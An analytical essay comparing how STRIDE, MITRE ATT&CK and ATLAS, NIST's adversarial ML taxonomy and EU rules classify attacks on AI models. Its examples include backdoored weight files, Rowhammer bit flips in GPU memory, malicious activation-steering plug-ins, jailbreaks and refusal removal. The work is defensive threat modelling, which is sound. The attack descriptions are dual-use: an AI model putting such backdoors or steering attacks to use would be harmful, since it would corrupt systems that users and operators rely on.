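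The label "elevation of privilege" can also cover very different problems. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues changed the GPU's page tables and then took control of the host computer, which is elevation of privilege in the ordinary sense. To prevent this attack, the operator would have to stop one customer's memory accesses from affecting another's, and restricting the agent's tools would not help.

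### Published mappings disagree

Others who have applied STRIDE to AI don't agree on where attacks belong. Sophos sorts attacks by the six STRIDE categories and by whether they affect the infrastructure, the interface or the model. It lists "model Trojan", a model with a hidden trigger, under spoofing, apparently because such a model passes for a normal one. Sophos describes it as working as expected for most prompts. Yet it lists dataset poisoning, one way of making such a model, under tampering. It lists a compromised model supply chain under both spoofing and elevation of privilege.

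*Talk is (Not) Cheap* sorts 507 types of attacks and attack-generation methods into a grid with four rows, one per target, and matches each row to a STRIDE category. Bypassing a model's safety training counts as tampering, hijacking its tools as elevation of privilege, extracting information as information disclosure, and disrupting the service as denial of service. According to the paper, spoofing and repudiation do not apply to attacks made while a model is in use.

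| Attack | Sophos | *Talk is (Not) Cheap* |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (a prompt that defeats safety training) | Spoofing, tampering or information disclosure | Tampering |
| Model with a hidden trigger | Spoofing | Outside its scope |
| Poisoned training data | Tampering | Outside its scope |
| Activation steering | No entry | Tampering |
| Copying a model through its answers | Information disclosure | Information disclosure |

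The clearest conflict is over how to classify jailbreaks. Sophos treats them as a form of prompt injection, which it classifies as spoofing and tampering in its table but as spoofing and information disclosure in its text. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* rules out spoofing for jailbreaks. It doesn't cover attacks on training, so the two sources don't conflict over backdoored models.

Both positions on jailbreaks are defensible. Someone who gets a model to break its rules by posing as a developer has both impersonated someone and bypassed a safeguard. STRIDE has a category for each description but no rule for choosing between them.

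*Talk is (Not) Cheap* does give a rule for one boundary, between safety bypass (classed as tampering) and tool hijacking (classed as elevation of privilege). An attack is safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and tool hijacking if it succeeds only when the model takes an action. The paper separates them because filtering content helps against harmful text, whereas access controls help against harmful actions.

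Such rules seem to make classification more consistent. When a second AI model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it chose the same row 94.5% of the time. However, about three-quarters of the types are in the safety bypass row, so two classifiers choosing rows at random in those proportions would agree about 58% of the time. The second model chose the same grid cell (both target and technique) 80.5% of the time. Two people who independently coded 115 samples agreed on the cell 86.1% of the time.

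The paper has particular trouble with attacks on internal computation. It limits itself to attacks made through the model's input, but includes activation steering and the removal of refusals, which need access to the model's internals. It acknowledges this tension in an appendix, explaining that these attacks still happen while the model is running. Oddly, the row for case E, in which an owner removes the refusals from their own copy, classifies the change as tampering even though the owner authorised it.

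In its 2019 guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft adapted threat modeling to machine learning. It told reviewers to assume that an attacker may have compromised their training data. It also listed attacks specific to machine learning, including backdoored models from a malicious supplier, and compared them with threats to ordinary software. The guidance focused on data, queries and suppliers, and had no separate entry for changing the weights or activations of a running model.

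In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), Mauri and Damiani proposed STRIDE-AI, which begins with a list of assets. For each asset, such as a dataset or a trained model, the analyst works out how it could fail and then which STRIDE threat could cause the failure. This avoids some of the trouble with diagrams, because the analyst considers an asset even if it sits inside a process, as long as it is on the list.

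Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, also starts from assets and gives model parameters a separate entry. Another entry covers input embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts its input into, so the scheme includes at least some activations. Karagjaur checked the scheme against an open-weight model, Mistral Small 3.1, and found that all but one of its seven system assets were fully represented. The experiment that followed was a jailbreak, so it tested an attack through the input rather than on the parameters.

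### Is STRIDE meant for sorting at all?

A defender of STRIDE could reply that this disagreement doesn't matter, because the categories are meant to help people think of threats. Shostack takes this position on PHANTOM-B, a STRIDE-like list of eight threats for companies that use language models. The list is "intended to be used as prompts, rather than categories", and Shostack accepts that users may find threats that don't fit easily in one place.

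The same argument applies to STRIDE in a design review. If one engineer thinks of bit flips under tampering and another thinks of them under elevation of privilege, the team will still discuss them, and it loses nothing by listing them twice. The overlap can even help, as in case A, where each category leads to a different defence. When STRIDE is used this way, two analysts don't need to choose the same category.

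STRIDE still needs to prompt an analyst to think of the threat, and for activations it often won't. The word "tampering" is broad enough to cover a changed activation, but an analyst who has drawn the model as one process and is thinking about files and prompts probably won't think of that. Shostack concedes that STRIDE may not always deal with threats unique to language models. PHANTOM-B doesn't fill this gap, since it has no item for changing a model's internal values. Cases B and C would have to go under "missing security engineering", which Shostack describes as a catch-all.

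People also use the categories for sorting, whatever their designers intended. If a security team reports that it has dealt with tampering, readers can't tell whether it signed its weight files, isolated its GPUs or restricted its plug-ins. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* uses STRIDE categories to judge how well public tests cover attacks on language models. It found that none of the six test suites it examined covered attacks on model internals. Four of the six deal only with safety bypass, which the paper counts as tampering. A company could run all four and get many results labelled as tampering without testing any direct change to weights or activations.

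STRIDE therefore does reasonably well on the first test, that every attack has a place, provided the analyst has noticed the attack. Cases A, B and C fit under tampering. Case D, the text that wipes a model's memory, could go under tampering or denial of service, and only case E doesn't fit naturally into any category. STRIDE does badly on the second test without extra rules. The breadth of the tampering category does the most harm on the third test, that the place points to the right defence, because a file hash is the obvious defence against tampering and would stop none of cases A, B or C.

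### What ATT&CK means by manipulating data

ATT&CK is much more specific than STRIDE. MITRE compiles it from observed attacks, and security teams use it to describe intrusions and check whether they could detect them. It groups attackers' methods, called techniques, by their goals, called tactics. Many techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. Version 20, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

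Data Manipulation is the ATT&CK technique that sounds closest to tampering with weights and activations. It is listed under Impact, the tactic that covers the harm an attacker ultimately does. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) defines it as inserting, deleting or changing data to influence outcomes or hide activity. Its three sub-techniques, for stored, transmitted and runtime data, look much like the three states in NIST's broad definition of data integrity. If the two sets matched, weight files would go under stored data, a cache sent between machines under transmitted data, and activations under runtime data.

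Stored Data Manipulation suits a weight file. MITRE defines it as changing data at rest, which can include data in custom formats. An employee who edited the weight file on a company's server would fit this definition exactly, and the listed defences would help: encrypting the data, restricting who can change files, and keeping backups on another system. To detect such changes, MITRE advises looking for unexpected programs altering important files.

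Case A fits less well because nobody alters a file on the victim's computer, which also made it hard to classify under STRIDE. The victim downloads a bad file and then fine-tunes it. Both are expected activities, so a monitor for unexpected changes would not detect them. Restoring a backup would bring back the same backdoor. Supply Chain Compromise, which ATT&CK lists under the Initial Access tactic, is a better match. An analyst can record both techniques if an attacker broke into a reputable publisher's system and edited the file there. MITRE's examples for stored data include a similar case, in which the malware SUNSPOT replaced a source file while the software company SolarWinds was building its Orion product, so that the finished product contained a backdoor.

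Transmitted Data Manipulation covers altering data on its way to storage or another system. MITRE includes data moving over a network or between programs on one computer, such as when malware watches the clipboard for a cryptocurrency address and substitutes the attacker's. An attacker who altered activations on their way between two machines, or a KV cache on its way back from main memory, would fit this description. MITRE's advice to encrypt the data and compare hashes at the two ends also applies to these attacks, and the checksum that Yamamoto and Matsuura propose for cached blocks uses the same idea.

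MITRE defines Runtime Data Manipulation more narrowly than the name suggests, as changing data "as it is accessed and displayed to an end user", which can be done by altering the program that displays it. For example, an accounting program could show a false balance while the true one stays in the database. In MITRE's *Runtime Data Manipulation*, the companion defence catalogue D3FEND links the technique to a modified executable file. The definition concerns the last step before a person sees the data, whereas activations come much earlier and users never see them.

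Case B therefore doesn't fit Data Manipulation. The weight file is intact, so nobody has changed data at rest. The weights have already reached GPU memory, so they're not in transit, and the model doesn't display them to anyone. The recommended monitoring looks for changes to files, so it would miss a flipped bit in memory even if an analyst counted weights that sit there for weeks as stored data. ATT&CK's privilege escalation techniques partly cover GPUBreach, because it takes over the host computer. They don't cover the simpler GPUHammer attack, which ruined a model's accuracy without gaining any privileges.

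Case C comes closer to the runtime definition because the attacker wants to influence what a user sees and decides, but it still doesn't fit. In the accounting example, a correct balance exists and the program misreports it. The steering plug-in acts before the model has produced any recommendation, so there is no correct one to misreport. The display program accurately shows what the model wrote, so an investigator who followed the definition would inspect that program and find nothing wrong. Supply Chain Compromise could describe how the plug-in arrived, but not what it does to the activations.

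### AI in version 20

MITRE has started adding AI to ATT&CK itself. Its summary of version 20 mentions new techniques that target or use AI. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists two new ones, Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, under Execution, the tactic for getting a system to run something for the attacker. The matrix also has Query Public AI Services under Reconnaissance and Generate Content under Resource Development. Those two tactics cover preparations for an attack, so the AI there is the attacker's tool rather than the target.

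None of these four techniques covers a change to weights or activations. The two prompt injection techniques cover input attacks, but they fit case D poorly because its hostile text gives the model no new task.

MITRE has a separate taxonomy for machine learning, ATLAS, so ATT&CK does not need to cover every attack on AI. Part of the gap also exists because ATT&CK records attacks that criminals and spies have been observed carrying out, so it would not normally include the attacks in cases B and C, which researchers carried out in experiments. Rees sensibly advises students to treat the matrix as a vocabulary and not as a checklist, but teams that check their defences against every technique do not follow this advice.

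ATT&CK's strengths and weaknesses are close to the reverse of STRIDE's. Its Data Manipulation technique does not cover a bit flip in loaded weights or a steering plug-in, so it fails the first test, which STRIDE mostly passes. Two analysts who read the definitions carefully would probably agree about that, and about where an edited weight file or an altered cache transfer belongs. When an attack does fit, the entry lists specific defences and signs of the attack. But an analyst who goes by the name alone could file activation tampering under "runtime data" and would then end up checking display software.

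MITRE does revise categories that combine different problems. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers attackers who hide while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment, which covers those who disable or alter the tools (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). Runtime Data Manipulation would need a similar split between values that a program displays and values that it is still computing.

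## How NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy classifies them

NIST's voluntary taxonomy, published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2, handles changes to a model's weights well if they happen before the model goes into service. It has no clear category for changing the weights of a running model, and none for changing activations. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy specifically for machine learning, so it should suit attacks on a model's internals better than STRIDE and ATT&CK, which come from ordinary computer security.

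### Five features of an attack

The taxonomy classifies each attack by five features:

1. The type of system. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, as an image classifier does. Generative AI produces content, as a language model does.
2. The stage in the model's life at which the attack happens, either training or deployment.
3. The attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI it can also be to enable misuse.
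4. The attacker's capabilities, such as control over some of the training data.
5. The attacker's knowledge of the system, which ranges from complete (white-box) through partial (gray-box) to almost none (black-box).

The knowledge scale works even for attacks on activations. In CacheTrap, the bit-flip attack on the KV cache, the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues give this combination as an example of gray-box knowledge.

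The goals are less helpful, partly because "integrity" has a different meaning here. In NIST's general definitions, data lose their integrity when someone alters them without permission, but in this taxonomy an integrity violation means forcing a system to perform badly and produce the outputs an attacker wants. A doctored photograph that fools a classifier therefore violates integrity, even though nobody has altered the classifier. An input attack and a weight edit with the same aim get the same label, so an analyst can't tell from the goal whether anyone has changed the model.

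Poisoning usually counts as an attack on availability if it degrades a model on nearly every input, and as an attack on integrity if it affects only a chosen few. GPUHammer's bit flips ruined an image classifier's accuracy, so by this convention it attacked availability, even though the classifier kept answering on time.

### Three identifiers for model poisoning

NIST gives most classes of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.011, so that people can refer to them consistently. Model poisoning, the class closest to weight tampering, has three identifiers. The table shows where each one appears in the index.

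| Heading in the index | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning (.011) | No model poisoning |
| Integrity violations (.02) | Model poisoning (.026) | No model poisoning |
| Privacy compromises (.03) | No model poisoning | No model poisoning |
| Misuse violations (.04) | No such heading | No model poisoning |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

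Four of the headings are attackers' goals, but "supply chain" is a route of attack. An attacker who publishes an image classifier with a backdoor violates integrity through the supply chain, so both .026 and .051 apply.

For generative AI, model poisoning has an identifier only when it comes through the supply chain. If an attacker flips one bit in the memory of a graphics card running an image classifier, an analyst can at least argue for .011. If the card is running a language model, the only candidate is .051, which is wrong because no supplier was involved. The missing identifier may be an oversight, since a diagram in the same document sorts attacks on generative AI by goal and includes model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues' publication page has warned since June 2025 of an error on the first page of the index, but the page doesn't describe the error.

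Case A, the poisoned weight file, fits .051 very well. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who offer pre-trained models with backdoors and cite research in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning and further safety training. Classifying the file this way doesn't require comparing it with a clean original, which may not exist.

Vassilev and colleagues also give good advice for this class. They warn that ordinary scanning of model files is not enough, and that users may be unable to audit weights as they would open-source code. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage its outputs can do. An analyst using STRIDE would probably reach this defence only by classifying case A as elevation of privilege.

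### What "model control" covers

Model poisoning relies on model control, a capability the glossary defines as control over a model's parameters. In the generative AI examples, attackers can change the parameters through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available. In the predictive AI examples, attackers insert a hidden trigger or send malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and a central server combines their changes.

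The GPUHammer attacker arguably has model control by the glossary's definition, because flipping a bit in a weight changes a parameter. But "control" overstates the attacker's power. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can change any weight by any amount, whereas the GPUHammer researchers could make only the few bit flips that were possible on their card.

Model control does not cover activations. The taxonomy mentions activations in two contexts, and neither involves an attacker changing them directly. One is backdoor detection, where defenders may measure activations to reconstruct a trigger or use them to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones. The other is quantisation, which stores weights and activations at lower precision to save memory and computing time. In case C, the steering plug-in that slants shopping advice, the weights stay the same by definition, so the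 attacker does not have model control.

The list for predictive AI also includes source code control, the ability to modify the machine learning algorithm's code, including its random-number generator and third-party libraries. This is the closest match to program tampering. It loosely describes the GPUBreach attack on cuBLAS, although that attacker changed an instruction in memory rather than source code. It better describes DiffusionHijack, which tampers with a random-number generator. However, DiffusionHijack targets a generative model, and the list for generative AI does not include source code control.

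That list contains control over training data, queries, outside resources such as web pages, and the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues introduce all four as capabilities for "controlling inputs to the GenAI model or system". This wording is loose, because a model's parameters are not inputs to it, but it fits the other three, in which the attacker supplies malicious content and the computation then runs as designed. No entry covers an attacker who interferes with the computation while it runs.

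### The stage rule

The taxonomy assigns most classes of attack to either training or deployment. During training, an attacker who controls the data, their labels, the model's parameters or the code can poison the model. After deployment, attackers of predictive AI alter inputs to cause mistakes, or send queries to extract secrets or slow the system down. Attackers of generative AI mostly exploit prompts, documents the model retrieves, careless handling of its outputs, and agents that act on those outputs.

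An attacker could make the same change to one weight at any of three times. A change made during training is model poisoning, and one made in a file that a supplier distributes is supply chain model poisoning. Changing the weight in GPU memory produces the same altered model, but neither class fits because training has finished and no supplier was involved. The deployment-time classes don't fit either, because nobody has sent an unusual input or query.

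The taxonomy's definitions of model poisoning differ on whether this last change qualifies. According to the main text, these attacks try to "directly modify the trained ML model". A bit flip in a running model fits that description, at least if the damage counts as the "malicious functionality" the text also mentions. The glossary, however, defines poisoning as interference during training and gives modifying the training process as the example of model poisoning. An analyst could therefore cite NIST either to classify case B as model poisoning or to exclude it.

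Calling case B model poisoning would also point to the wrong defences. Most of those NIST lists for it filter or limit the updates that participants send in federated learning, or inspect a model for backdoors before deployment. These would not detect a weight that changed afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues do note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, such as accuracy. An operator who kept testing the running model would therefore soon notice GPUHammer's damage, though not a flip that affected only a few answers.

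Recording the stage at which an attack occurs is useful because a weight file and the copy in memory need different defences. But NIST's taxonomy has no class for weights that change after deployment.

### Rowhammer as a way to steal a model

The taxonomy's main text and glossary discuss Rowhammer, the technique behind case B, only as a way to steal information, not as a way to alter a model. Under model extraction (.031), a privacy attack, Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that used Rowhammer to help copy image-recognition models. The glossary describes Rowhammer as a fault-injection attack that lets an attacker "infer information about certain victim secrets stored in memory cells".

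A technique for changing bits can also be used to read them. Whether a memory cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can watch which of their own cells flip and work out what the victim has stored nearby, without changing any of the victim's data.

NIST published the taxonomy before GPUHammer appeared, which explains part of the omission. But Costales and colleagues had altered the parameters of running models in 2020, so the general idea of changing a model in memory was not new.

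The narrow definition has since been added to NIST's general glossary of computer security, where it is the only definition of *rowhammer attack*. An analyst who looked up the term there would record Rowhammer as a threat to confidentiality. If they then turned to the taxonomy's defences against model extraction, they would find advice to limit users' queries, watch for suspicious ones and make systems leak less, but none of these measures would reveal that a weight had changed.

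### The scope rule and the gap it leaves

NIST can reply that case B lies outside the taxonomy's scope. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform a model runs on, to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". They also say that their taxonomy isn't exhaustive and that NIST will update it. This division of labour is sensible because preventing Rowhammer takes expertise in memory hardware, and NIST has little reason to repeat the whole of computer security in a document about machine learning.

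The division depends on what counts as adversarial machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues define it as attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". GPUHammer does not do this. Flipping the highest scale bit of a number would cause the same damage in a weather simulation, so by this definition case B belongs to traditional cybersecurity. (So, presumably, does stealing a model with Rowhammer, which the taxonomy includes anyway.)

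However, not all the traditional taxonomies cover this case. Since ATT&CK's Data Manipulation technique leaves out weights already loaded into GPU memory, a team that used NIST's taxonomy for its models and ATT&CK for everything else would have no entry for GPUHammer. STRIDE's tampering category would cover the attack only if someone on the team had already thought of it. A catalogue of hardware flaws might also list Rowhammer, but it wouldn't show that the damaged number was part of a model.

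Case C, by contrast, meets NIST's own definition of adversarial machine learning, so under the scope rule NIST can't leave it to other taxonomies. A steering vector built from a model's average activations relies on statistical patterns the model has learned. The attack needs no flaw in the hardware or operating system, because the user installs the plug-in willingly.

An analyst could file the attack under the general supply chain heading (.05), since Vassilev and colleagues list third-party plug-ins among the things AI systems depend on. The only class under that heading is model poisoning (.051), which normally requires a change to the parameters. One passage extends the class to "components of the model" that contain malicious code, and a plug-in might count as one. The advice to record where components come from would then be useful, but searching the model for backdoors would find nothing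 because the model contains none.

If the analyst searched by the attack's effect instead, they would probably choose "misaligned outputs" (.027). This class describes case C almost exactly, and one of its examples is a chatbot that recommends fraudulent products. But the taxonomy discusses the class only as a result of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The defences include filtering instructions out of documents and training the model to trust some sources more than others. These would not help in case C, because it contains no hidden instructions.

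Vassilev and colleagues ask whether some concerns about AI security "fall outside of the scope of either [adversarial machine learning] or cybersecurity". Cases B and C don't, because B is clearly a cybersecurity problem and C is clearly a machine learning one. But the taxonomy a team would consult for each has no suitable class.

### Text that erases memory and owners who remove refusals

Case D, the text that wipes a model's memory, is easier to classify because it is an input attack. If a chatbot's own user writes the text, it is a direct prompting attack, a broad class that covers anything the main user does through queries. If someone else hides the text in a résumé, the closest class for generative AI is indirect prompt injection (.015), though this class doesn't quite fit because the text contains no instructions. Evasion (.022), in which a modified input makes a model misbehave, would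 describe the attack better, but the index lists it only for predictive AI.

The taxonomy handles case E, the owner who removes a model's refusals, better than STRIDE or ATT&CK does. Its misuse category (.04) covers deliberately getting around technical restrictions on what a system may do, including safety training. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything or deceive anyone. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "fine-tuning circumvention" (fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other safety measures) and list open weights as one way to gain the necessary model control.

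This covers only part of case E. An owner can also remove refusals by editing weights directly, which involves model control and misuse but isn't fine-tuning circumvention. An owner who uses a steering vector changes no parameters, so only the misuse goal applies. Even fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier, because the only class listed under .04 is prompt injection. A team that tracked threats by number could therefore record the goal but not the method.

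The definition also refers to restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. In case E, the developer imposed the restrictions, and the person removing them owns the copy. Vassilev and colleagues include open-weight models, so they evidently mean to count such changes as misuse, but the wording is unclear about whose restrictions matter once the developer has released the weights.

### The same vocabulary in European law

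Similar terms now appear in law. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This is broad enough to cover cases A to D, but not case E, because an owner changing their own copy is not an unauthorised third party.

The Article lists AI-specific attacks that a provider's defences must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion", confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". It describes model poisoning as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", which is narrower than NIST's definition. This description fits case A, in which a developer fine-tunes a poisoned download. Read literally, it would not cover a company that ran the same download without further training.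 It also doesn't fit bit flips in a running model or steering plug-ins.

These omissions matter less in the Act than in NIST's taxonomy, because the Act's list gives examples of what defences must include and its general duty still applies. Recital 76, in the Act's introductory text, also says that attackers may exploit the underlying computing infrastructure and that providers should take that infrastructure into account as appropriate. A provider of a high-risk system therefore can't dismiss case B simply because it is a hardware attack.

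The law firm Lewis Silkin has pointed out that the Act does little to explain the listed terms, and suggested consulting NIST's report until the EU gives more guidance. That would help with most of the terms, but a company that relied only on NIST to understand model poisoning would also inherit the confusion about attacks after deployment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses a simpler division, between factors that affect the model, its input data and its training data. Its category for the model doesn't depend on when someone changes the model.

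As of early December 2026, NIST's publication page did not mention a newer edition of the taxonomy. In Europe, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out how providers could meet Article 15(5). It includes a set of measures for each attack the Act lists and a clause on generative AI.

Some of the draft's definitions are broader than the Act's. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a model uses while running. Model evasion is any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or kinds of input, whether or not the attacker alters the inputs. Case C would count as evasion, because requests for shopping advice are one kind of input. A provider might still miss it, since "evasion" usually refers to disguising an input and few people would look under that term for a plug-in.

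Case B remains a problem because the draft makes the same division as NIST. It puts conventional security for computing infrastructure "outside the scope", although it emphasizes that those requirements still apply. A provider that followed the draft would therefore need another standard to deal with bit flips in GPU memory.

The draft opened for comments in May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC listed its publication for January 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had temporarily allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the consultation went well. If this draft skips the vote, any objections to its categories will have to be addressed in the next version.

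## How MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists classify them

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes altered model files in more detail than STRIDE, ATT&CK or NIST's taxonomy, and one of its entries fits the steering plug-in in case C. But its July 2026 release has no technique for memory faults or changes to activations. The closest description of weights that change while a model is running comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks.

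### Tactics, techniques and maturity levels

ATLAS organizes attacks into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, as ATT&CK does. MITRE links 14 of the 16 tactics to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, such as sending it queries, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model.

MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in ATLAS in September 2025. The July 2026 release, *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026), has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, and many of the additions concern AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a gap in one release may not last long.

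ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. ATLAS is therefore more open than ATT&CK, which mostly records what attackers have been seen doing. Only researchers have carried out the attacks in cases B and C, but that would be enough for a "Feasible" entry, so the lack of real incidents doesn't explain why ATLAS has no technique for bit flips.

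ATLAS marks Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), the technique closest to weight tampering, as "Realized", but gives that level to only one of its four sub-techniques.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Term changed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | The weights | θ | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | The model's layers or operations | f, and sometimes θ | Demonstrated |
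| Embed Malware | The model file, by adding malicious code | Often none | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | The template or settings that prepare the model's input | f | Demonstrated |

Embedded malware can attack the computer that loads a model file while the model itself works normally. A manager who saw "Realized" next to the main technique might conclude that criminals are already altering weights, but the label may reflect ordinary malware hidden in model files. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that helps users prioritise techniques by maturity, and a team that used it to keep only the "Realized" entries would exclude the entry for altered weights.

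MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic to ATLAS on 31 July 2026. It covers the backdoored chat templates from case A. ATLAS now distinguishes a change to θ from a change to f when both arrive in the same file. STRIDE's "tampering" and NIST's "model poisoning" do not make this distinction.

### Two definitions of a manipulated model

MITRE also rewrote the definition of the main technique, *Manipulate AI Model*, on 31 July. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, still uses the older wording. There, the attacker directly manipulates a model, which gives them "a persistent change in the system". In the new version, the attacker manipulates "an AI model artifact or its bundled components" and may aim to change the system's behaviour, introduce malicious code or establish lasting malicious functions.

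The two versions exclude a bit flip in GPU memory for different reasons. Under the old definition, the loaded weights count as part of the model, so the attacker has changed the model. But the change isn't persistent in the sense ATLAS uses elsewhere, which is surviving restarts and other interruptions, because a flipped bit disappears when the server restarts. An analyst could reply that a server may run for weeks without restarting, long enough for the flipped bit to do a great deal of damage.

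Under the new definition, persistence is only one of several possible aims, so a temporary change could qualify. The obstacle is now the word "artifact", because a bit flip in memory changes neither a file nor anything bundled with one. MITRE counts model parameters among AI artifacts in a different entry, about attackers who collect public material, so an analyst could stretch the word to cover the copy loaded in memory. But in its advice on verifying artifacts, MITRE recommends comparing checksums to make sure nobody has modified "the file", and it assigns this check to stages before deployment.

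MITRE's sub-technique *Poison AI Model* covers attackers who manipulate a model's weights to change its behaviour or performance, and lists "directly manipulating its weights" as one method. It also includes a general loss of performance, which GPUHammer caused. An analyst who read only this entry would reasonably put case B there, but one who started from the main technique would first ask whether the attacker had changed an artifact and might never reach the sub-technique. ATLAS therefore does poorly on the second test, that two analysts choose the same place, because a sub-technique should be narrower than its parent and this one is broader.

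### Case A as a chain of techniques

The poisoned download fits well because ATLAS lets an analyst record each step of an attack separately. The attacker first publishes the model, which matches Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, another technique added in July. MITRE says the model may be new or an altered version of a legitimate one, so the analyst doesn't need a clean original to compare it with. The victim's download counts as AI Supply Chain Compromise. MITRE says victims most commonly use such models as a base for fine-tuning, as the developer in case A does. The backdoor in the weights falls under Poison AI Model. Finally, the agent sends confidential information to the attacker's server, which is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.

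Recording the whole chain leads to better defences than recording any one step. Comparing checksums fails here, as it did under STRIDE, because the attacker is the publisher. Testing the model for backdoor triggers, which MITRE also recommends, might work but could miss a trigger nobody thought to try. For the last step, MITRE recommends restricting the agent's permissions and asking a person to approve its actions, which limits the damage even when the backdoor goes unnoticed. A team that recorded only Poison AI Model could miss these measures, because MITRE links them to tool misuse rather than to altered weights.

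### Case B and the entries that look relevant

Poison AI Model is the only ATLAS technique that comes close to describing GPUHammer. MITRE lists Manipulate AI Model under Persistence and AI Attack Staging but not under Impact, the tactic for the harm an attacker ultimately does. That makes sense for a poisoned file, where altering the model prepares for later harm, but in GPUHammer the altered weight is itself the harm. Impact does include Erode AI Model Integrity, but MITRE defines that as degrading a model's performance with adversarial inputs, and the GPUHammer attacker sends no inputs.

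Several other names in ATLAS could mislead someone searching for cases B or C.

| Name in ATLAS | What a reader might expect | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt AI Model | Damage to a victim's model | Breaking a malicious file on purpose so that scanners cannot read it |
| Hardware | Attacks on a GPU in use | Interference with the hardware supply chain |
| Memory | GPU memory, or a model's internal state | Notes that an assistant saves between conversations |
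| Activation Triggers | Changes to activations | Events that start an AI agent, such as an incoming email |
| Runtime Response | Tampering with a running model | Malicious content returned by an agent's tool |

The hardware entry does not fit GPUHammer, even though it mentions GPUs by name, because the attacker exploited a weakness in a genuine card and did not interfere with how the card was made or delivered. Escape to Host fits the part of GPUBreach in which the attacker took control of the host computer, but it describes the access they gained and not what they did to the model.

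ATLAS also lists 37 defences, but none deals with memory faults. One restricts access to stored models, and another authenticates users of a running model and monitors their queries. The attacker in case B avoids both because the attack involves neither opening the weight file nor querying the model. "Memory Hardening" protects an agent's saved notes, not the hardware memory that holds the weights. The most useful defence is to keep validating the model after deployment. This would quickly reveal a collapse in accuracy, but it might miss a bit flip that affected only a few answers.

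### Case C and "behaviour-shaping" components

The steering plug-in is an artifact, because someone published it and the user downloaded it. It is less clear whether it is part of the model. It doesn't come bundled with the model, so under the July wording it falls outside the Manipulate AI Model technique. But MITRE's explanation of how to test defences against that technique mentions trying to change or replace "models, weights, adapters, and related configuration". An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user can load alongside a model, often from a separate file. If the technique covers adapters, it arguably also covers a steering plug-in that does much the same job.

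The sub-technique for model architecture more closely matches how the attack works. It includes adding a separate network that changes the model's behaviour depending on the input. MITRE illustrates this with research in which researchers extracted image-recognition models from Android apps and inserted a small network trained to recognise a visual trigger. When the trigger appeared, added logic replaced the model's answer with one the researchers had chosen. The plug-in in case C also has a small trained component that decides when to intervene. But the researchers rebuilt the app with the altered model inside it, so comparing that model with the original would have exposed the change, whereas case C leaves the model file unchanged.

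Unsafe AI Artifacts is a better entry. It is a sub-technique of User Execution, which covers attacks that depend on a victim loading or running something. In July, MITRE broadened the sub-technique to cover artifacts that cause harm when a victim uses them for inference, even if they otherwise work as expected. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the artifact can alter a model's outputs or safety behaviour through functions that the software deliberately supports. This closely describes case C, where the steering library allows plug-ins to write activations and a malicious plug-in uses that permission to favour a brand.

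MITRE's entry is an imperfect fit because its examples of unsafe artifacts include models, templates, settings and code that processes inputs or outputs, but not steering vectors, and it doesn't mention activations. An analyst would learn that the plug-in could be dangerous, but not where to look for its effects. MITRE's logging advice also covers a model's inputs and outputs and an agent's intermediate steps, but not the values passed between layers. An investigator could still use the logs to rerun recorded prompts with the plug-in removed and see whether the shopping advice changed.

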